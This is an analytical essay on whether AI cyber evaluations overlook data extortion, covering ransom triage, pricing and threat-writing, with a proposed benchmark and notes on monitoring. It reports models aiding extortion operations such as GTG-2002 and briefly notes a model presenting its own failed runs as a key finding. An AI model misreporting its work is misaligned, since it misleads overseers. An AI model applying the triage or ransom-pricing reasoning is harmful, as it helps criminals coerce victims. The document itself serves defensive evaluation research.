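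That figure covers disallowed cyber assistance. A request for a ransom note is fairly easy to recognize as criminal, but a request to sort stolen files can look like ordinary office work. OpenAI refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, but a criminal who turns to the model only after the theft may give OpenAI little reason to consider the account higher-risk.

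In the Ransomware 3.0 experiment, the larger model could refuse to read the victim's files and still write the ransom note. A tester who asked only for the note would have concluded that the model was willing to help with extortion and missed the refusal that hindered the extortion most.

Persuasion experiments, such as the one on donation appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, are closer to extortion messaging because they can measure whether people act on what a model writes. But an extortionist also has the victim's files, and success with donation appeals doesn't show that a model would know how to use them. A model that writes well might still threaten a company with the wrong document.

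### What British officials expected

In January 2024, before there was much public evidence, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would almost certainly make attacks on Britain more damaging, because attackers would be able to analyse stolen data "faster and more effectively". It also expected AI's ability to summarise to help attackers pick out valuable material to steal.

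The assessment rated how much AI would help at each stage of an attack over the next two years. Its scale rose from "minimal uplift" to "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift". It rated exfiltration as "uplift" for every kind of attacker, from novices to the most capable states. It rated moving through a network as "minimal uplift" for skilled attackers and no uplift for novices.

GTG-2002, which Anthropic reported 19 months later, fits the forecast about stolen data. The forecast about moving through networks was less accurate. Claude helped the operator of GTG-2002 move between machines, and by 2026 Aur0ra's agents were doing so with little supervision.

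The exfiltration rating is hard to interpret because the table has no separate row for analysing data. Officials may have been thinking mainly of analysis, mainly of copying, or of both. The table also has no row for setting or negotiating a ransom.

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, lists processing stolen data, a use of AI the agency had earlier predicted, among the things attackers were almost certainly already doing with it. It's the last item on the list, and the assessment doesn't return to it. The document focuses on intrusion, and NCSC expects the most significant development to be AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws.

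The NCSC considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The Zero Energy runs suggest that by November 2026 models were technically closer to carrying out such attacks than the NCSC had expected, at least on a network with nobody defending it.

The NCSC's assessments are officials' judgements, based on classified intelligence as well as public material. Readers can't examine the cases behind them, so the assessments are better evidence that the NCSC took AI triage of stolen data seriously than of how often criminals used it.

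### Could extortion trigger OpenAI's threshold?

AI companies use cyber tests partly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the level called Critical if it can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

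Extortion is irrelevant to the first route but could be part of the second, because "make this company pay" is a high-level goal. If a model given only that instruction broke into a well-defended company, chose the most damaging files, set a ransom and negotiated a payment, it could reasonably be said to have carried out an end-to-end attack.

But extortion alone couldn't trigger the threshold. A model that receives files someone else stole hasn't attacked a hardened target, however much money it extracts. GTG-2002 probably wouldn't qualify either, because a person directed the operation and it got in through VPN gateways that a scan had shown to be vulnerable.

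In practice, evaluators don't require a model to obtain a payment before they judge how dangerous it is. According to Constantin, AISI said its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached Critical, the highest level. Those runs ended with a password hash. Stopping there makes sense if the worry is a model that can break into almost anything. But a model can then reach Critical without anyone checking what it would do with a victim's data, and one that is excellent at extortion but mediocre at hacking would stay below that level.

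### Why the tests take this shape

Ease of grading probably explains much of why cyber benchmarks stop before extortion. A program can check a flag instantly, and Liu and colleagues describe capture-the-flag tasks as easy to grade even while criticising them as unrealistic. Automatic checking makes large evaluations practical. McFadyen and colleagues used results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each, or 3,550 attempts in all. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, too much in total for any team of experts to read.

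A program can't easily check whether a document would hurt a company. In the opioid lawsuit study, the expert and the junior lawyers often disagreed even about whether a document was relevant, which is a simpler question. A ransom demand is harder still to check, because an invented victim has made no real payment to compare it with.

The models in these cyber tests also got clear feedback from the software on whether they had completed the task, so they could try something else if they hadn't. A gang gets one negotiation with each victim and rarely learns whether a different demand would have brought in more.

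Still, researchers do run tests without a single right answer when they care enough about the subject. The same paper by McFadyen and colleagues includes 100 medical conversations, which a second AI model marked against criteria written by physicians. The difficulty of marking therefore only partly explains why cyber tests stop where they do.

The tests also stop before extortion partly because governments and AI companies fear attacks on critical systems most. OpenAI's threshold refers to such systems, and AISI built a range around industrial equipment. An attack on a power station could endanger a whole region, while extortion usually costs one organisation money, even if the stolen files then harm the people named in them. Testers with limited time therefore have a reason to start with attacks on critical systems.

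The tests also follow the habits of security professionals, who have little reason to practise extortion. Liu and colleagues model their attacks on penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its network. The tester's work ends with a report to the client and doesn't include searching personnel files for scandals or estimating how much the directors would pay to hide them. Lockheed Martin's seven stages have a similar bias because defenders use them to find points where they can interrupt an attack, which the victim's security staff can no longer do once a gang is reading the stolen files on its own computers.

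Critics of the existing tests have mostly asked them to cover more of the intrusion phase. Rodriguez and colleagues say that evaluations concentrate on exploiting flaws and neglect reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a network once inside). Liu and colleagues wanted bigger networks. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI planned ranges with stronger defences, monitoring, and people or software that respond to the attack.

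Better models add to this pressure because testers have to keep replacing simulated break-ins that have become too easy. Zero Energy is a much harder range than The Last Ones, but it stops earlier in the crime, before the model has to copy any of the company's research.

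## Whether the omission matters, and what tests could add

Leaving extortion out of cyber tests does harm only if hacking scores can't predict how much AI helps criminals extort victims, and if someone would act differently if they knew. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good, but the second is harder to establish.

### The case for testing extortion

Ransom negotiation has traditionally required people, whereas software can copy and encrypt files by itself. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, lists negotiation among a gang's most time-consuming steps, along with researching victims and moving through networks by hand. If negotiation limits how many victims a gang can extort, a model that helps with it could let the gang extort more, and no intrusion test would measure that help.

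The study's figures suggest that an ordinary gang is some way from this limit. They are for a ten-person group that attacks small and medium-sized companies about 200 times a year. About 6.4% of the attacks succeed technically, which gives the group 13 victims to negotiate with. If each negotiation took a week of one member's time, all 13 would take that member a quarter of the year.

Human time matters much more to a gang that hacks many victims at once, as Cl0p did through MOVEit. It would also matter to the ten-person group if AI hacking brought it 130 victims a year. Negotiating would then occupy two and a half people full-time, and reading the stolen files would take additional time.

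Models also became useful for sorting stolen data well before they could break into a hardened network. The smaller model in the Ransomware 3.0 experiment found most of the planted files in 2025, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's Zero Energy range. A company that considers extortion only after a model gets an alarming hacking score could release several generations of models that are already useful to data thieves.

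Uren claims that technically minded gangs use AI to hack, while sophisticated ones use it to negotiate. If true, this would strengthen the case that the omission matters. Uren's main example is FulcrumSec, which called Novo Nordisk's security "absolutely catastrophic". Uren reads this as an attempt to interest class-action lawyers, which would add the threat of lawsuits to that of the leak.

If Uren is right, hacking tests mostly measure how much AI helps criminals who are bad at making money from hacking. But the claim is based on very few gangs, and INC, an established gang, uses AI to hack. Calling a gang sophisticated because it negotiates well also makes the claim true almost by definition. The cases better support the more modest claim that gangs use AI for different parts of the crime and that testing one part reveals little about the others.

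### How risk models treat extortion

In its study, SaferAI tries to estimate harm from test scores. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of criminal groups, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. For ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, the estimate is roughly $102 million of damage a year, based on ten groups making 200 attempts each, a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million of damage per success.

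The researchers then estimated how these quantities would change if criminals had AI that could solve increasingly hard tasks from Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop, notes that this method can help identify the bottleneck steps in an attack.

Extortion does appear in the models. The table gives the most likely values for the small-company scenario. The figures with AI come from five simulated security specialists, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

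| Step | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves all the test tasks | Test behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% | BountyBench |
| Gaining privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% | BountyBench |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% | Cybench |
| Collecting data | 90% | No estimate | No estimate | None |
| Encrypting systems | 80% | 82% | 84% | Cybench |
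| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | 34% | 30% | Cybench |
| Size of a ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 | Cybench |

Hacking puzzles are an odd basis for predicting whether a company will pay. The researchers acknowledge that neither test suits ransom negotiation. They chose Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang can encrypt files, which may affect the negotiation. This reasoning doesn't apply to a gang that steals data without encrypting files. They also thought the size of the ransom probably had little to do with either test.

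The chance of payment rises from 30% to 34% and then falls back to 30% as the AI improves. Better AI is unlikely to make victims less willing to pay, so the fall is probably noise. The simulated experts sometimes gave lower estimates for harder tasks, perhaps because they were judging how relevant each puzzle was to the step, and solving a harder cryptography puzzle doesn't obviously make an AI a better negotiator.

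The estimates leave out data triage almost entirely. The collection step includes searching for valuable files, and the researchers put its chance of success at 90% without AI. To save effort, they didn't ask for new estimates on steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This makes sense for steps that simply work or fail, but collection counts as a success even if a gang copies a whole file server and never finds the insurance policy, so better sorting can't raise the estimated chance of success.

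Even if AI made extortion much more effective, the effect would look small in this model, because it measures the victim's losses, which are mostly recovery costs. A successful attack costs the victim $815,000 on average, of which $650,000 is for recovery and $165,000 is the ransom (a 30% chance of paying $550,000). If AI doubled the share of victims who pay, the gang's income would double, but the damage per attack would rise by only 20%. The extra income might attract more criminals, but the model would not reflect this because the researchers tied the number of groups to BountyBench scores.

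The study's conclusion that AI would give "minimal to marginal" help with extortion came from the simulated experts. Nine human experts also considered the small-company scenario, and one of their biggest disagreements was over whether AI would help get victims to pay. Those who expected it to help thought it would find more material to use as leverage and write better threats for criminals with poor English. The sceptics replied that company policy often decides whether a victim pays, and that professional negotiators would be far better than the AI.

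The human experts also discussed whether hacking scores could predict negotiating skill. In older models, most abilities improved together, so a model that coded well usually wrote well too. Newer training methods can make a model much better at technical work without improving its writing as much. If so, hacking scores may now predict skill at extortion less well than they used to.

One of the study's nine scenarios is close to data-only extortion. In it, one to three criminals with about $10,000 buy stolen passwords, take an organisation's data and threaten to release it. The simulated experts expected AI to cause one of the largest increases in the number of attacks in this scenario, but no improvement in the attacks' success rate with the AI of late 2025. For ransomware against large companies, they thought current AI tools might make it harder to collect a big ransom. A human expert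 checked the simulated experts' figures for implausible values, but no human panel made its own estimates for these scenarios.

The low estimates for extortion could still be right, but the models would probably not have shown a large effect even if there was one. The researchers list the lack of tests for social skills as a limitation. They also excluded tests marked by an AI, which makes sense for consistency but rules out many practical ways to score persuasive writing.

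### Objections to testing it

Testers have a reason to start with intrusion, because a gang must steal files before it can sort them. But intrusion may not be the hardest step. Criminals can buy access, and RUSI argues that gangs already have more potential victims than they need. As AI makes intrusion easier, getting paid accounts for more of the remaining difficulty. The objection is therefore a good reason to test intrusion first, but not to leave extortion untested.

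Tests of extortion skills can distinguish between models if the tasks are hard enough. For example, only one model reliably spotted the affair in the Enron emails. Others might object that nearly every model would pass because extortion relies on ordinary document review and writing, but that is true only of easy tests, such as finding a file with "passwords" in its name.

This objection is stronger when a company is deciding whether to release a new model, because the company needs to know what the model adds to what criminals can already download. If a free model finds 58 damaging files and the new one finds 60, withholding the new one would achieve very little. An insurer or a hospital would still want to know that a thief can find about 60 damaging files with free software.

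AI companies' strictest safety thresholds are for severe harm, and a ransom paid by one company usually falls well short of that. But losses add up across many victims, as the $102 million estimate for ten groups shows. SaferAI's study measures only financial losses, though its examples of data extortion include the breach at Vastaamo, after which a hacker blackmailed therapy patients. A model that could write each patient a threat based on their own records might cause serious harm even without an attack on critical infrastructure. An extortion test could reveal this risk even if no safety threshold depended on the result.

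The hardest objection to answer is that a company couldn't do much about a bad result. Lawyers search large collections for incriminating documents, and breach responders search stolen files to find out whose data is in them. A model that refused to do this for criminals would often refuse lawyers and breach responders too.

As a hypothetical example, suppose customers use a model for 10 million document reviews, of which 100 are criminal. A filter that catches 90% of the criminal reviews and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would block 90 criminal reviews and about 10,000 legitimate ones, or more than 100 legitimate reviews for each criminal one.

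An AI company could still stop its models from writing threats or setting ransoms, which few legitimate customers need. Organisations can also respond without an AI company's help by deleting old records, encrypting sensitive ones and running the same kind of search on their own files to see what a thief would find. They could learn from a test how much such a search is likely to miss.

The objections therefore weaken the case for using an extortion test to decide whether to release a model, but they apply much less to running one to inform defenders.

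### Tests of general work as a substitute

If extortion is mostly office work, tests of office work might already measure the relevant skills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models its own staff's tasks and graded the results as it would grade an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

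In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. It had the right data but misjudged what was important. A similar mistake would matter in data triage, because a model sorting stolen files could take a failed database export as evidence that a company had destroyed records.

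Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. This suggests that the best models may still be unreliable at picking the few most important documents out of a large collection.

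But this standard is much higher than a gang needs. Epoch wants work it can use without corrections, and Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. A gang can have someone check the results and may need only a few good documents, so a model that fails as a researcher could still be very useful for extortion.

Another general test, GDPx from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and cybersecurity (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). An extortionist needs some skill in all three. But a model can do well on separate legal and financial tasks and still be unable to work out, from a disorganized file server, which contract would frighten a particular company's board.

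GDPx and Epoch's test also rank models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx but scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. If the rankings differ even between two tests of valuable office work, neither test is likely to be a dependable guide to extortion. They can show roughly which tasks are difficult for models, but measuring triage requires a set of files for which the correct answers are already known.

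### A test someone could build

Testers could create 100,000 synthetic files for a fictional company and make 200 of them damaging. At 50 files an hour, a person would need 2,000 hours to read them all, about a year of full-time work. The model would have to list the 100 most damaging files, in order.

If 60 of those 100 files were damaging, the model's precision would be 60%. Its recall would be 30%, because it would have found 60 of the 200 damaging files. A random list of 100 would contain a damaging file about a fifth of the time. A person would need about 600 hours to find 60 damaging files by reading in random order, but only two hours to check the model's list.

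The comparison with random reading overstates how much the model helps, though, because a sensible criminal wouldn't read a company's files in random order. A fairer test would give one group of people a week with ordinary search software and a similar group a week with the same software and the model, then measure the difference. Testers should also run a simple keyword search by itself.

The choice of damaging files would largely determine what the test measured. Half could contain obvious secrets, such as passwords or medical records. The other half could be damaging only when compared with another file, as when a safety report contradicts what the company told its regulator. Testers should report separate scores for the two halves, because a high score on the obvious secrets could hide complete failure on the harder files.

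The collection also needs files that look alarming but aren't, including blank templates, fictional training exercises and information the company has already published. In GTG-1002, Claude mistook already public information for sensitive material. Testers should have several breach lawyers and negotiators label the files independently, then discard any file on which the labelers disagree. People should also review any unplanted file that a model ranks highly, since it might happen to be damaging.

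Such a test would be cheap to run. If the files averaged 2,000 tokens, a model would read 200 million tokens. At late-2026 prices, that would cost about $20 with GPT-6 Luna and $2,000 with GPT-6 Astra, not including the cost of generating answers. Most of the money would go towards creating believable files and paying people to label them.

One collection wouldn't be enough to tell similar models apart. If one model's top 100 included 60 damaging files and another's included 50, the difference could easily be chance. Testers would need roughly four collections per model to detect a gap of that size reliably.

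A test of ransom pricing could use the same fictional companies. Each would have a hidden reservation price, the most it would pay, based on facts in its files such as cash, insurance cover and the likely cost of a leak. In the simplest version, the model would make one demand and collect that amount if it is at or below the reservation price, and nothing otherwise.

The model should have to set ransom demands better than a simple rule does. In this example, three companies each have revenue of $20 million, and the rule sets each demand at 2% of revenue, in the middle of Black Basta's usual range.

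| Reservation price | Model's demand | Model collects | Rule's demand | Rule collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| $400,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | | $780,000 | | $800,000 |

The model clearly used information from the files, because its demand was lowest for the poorest company and highest for the richest. But it collected slightly less than the rule did because one demand was too high. A real test would need many more companies, and several rounds of bargaining would make it more realistic, because gangs usually lower their opening demands.

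The designers of the pricing test have to invent the reservation prices, so a model could score well by guessing their formula and still misjudge what real boards would pay. Negotiating firms could help by providing anonymised details of past cases, but they know only what a victim paid, and the victim might have been willing to pay more.

To test how well AI writes extortion messages, testers could have professional negotiators judge messages without knowing who wrote them. Some would come from models, some from people given the same files and time as the models, and some from real cases with the identifying details changed. The negotiators could rate how credible each threat was and say what they would advise the company to do and how much they would expect it to pay. Testers would separately check every factual claim against the files, because a frightening message might be full of false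 claims. The test would not require sending any messages to real victims.

Negotiators read threats as part of their job, so they may be harder to frighten than the people who receive them. Volunteers with experience as executives could play the fictional company's board and decide whether to pay. They would still know that no real money or patients were at stake, so the test would be more useful for comparing messages than for predicting payments.

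Testers should run every part of the test with the model's safeguards off, to measure what the model can do, and again with them on, to measure how much of that a criminal could get by asking. They should also keep the full collections and the best messages private, since criminals could use them to improve their own tools.

### What monitoring can reveal instead

An AI company can also monitor its own users for extortion, which shows what criminals choose to do, including things a test designer might not think of. A designer who had never heard of GTG-2002, for example, probably wouldn't have included a plan to blackmail a charity's donors one by one. Real cases also involve real files, with duplicates, missing pages and bad scans.

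Monitoring can't measure uplift, because nobody sees how the same criminal would have done without the model. It also covers only one company's models. A test can cover any model, including one that criminals haven't started using yet, and can compare the model's results with those of people working without it. But it can't show whether criminals will use the model or whether a real victim will pay.

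The two methods are most informative when their results differ. If a model did very well at triage but a company found almost no one using it that way, criminals might not have realized it could help, or they might be sorting files on their own computers. Negotiators could help distinguish these explanations by recording how often threats include details that someone could learn only by reading the files. If the model did badly but criminals used it often, they might be accepting mediocre work to save time, or they might overestimate what it can do.

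Test runs could also improve the monitoring. Anthropic is developing a classifier for operations like GTG-2002. Recordings of models sorting the fictional company's files would provide known examples of extortion, and recordings of lawyers and breach responders working on the same files would provide examples of legitimate work. Anthropic could then measure how often the classifier confuses the two, though real criminals would try harder than testers to look like lawyers.
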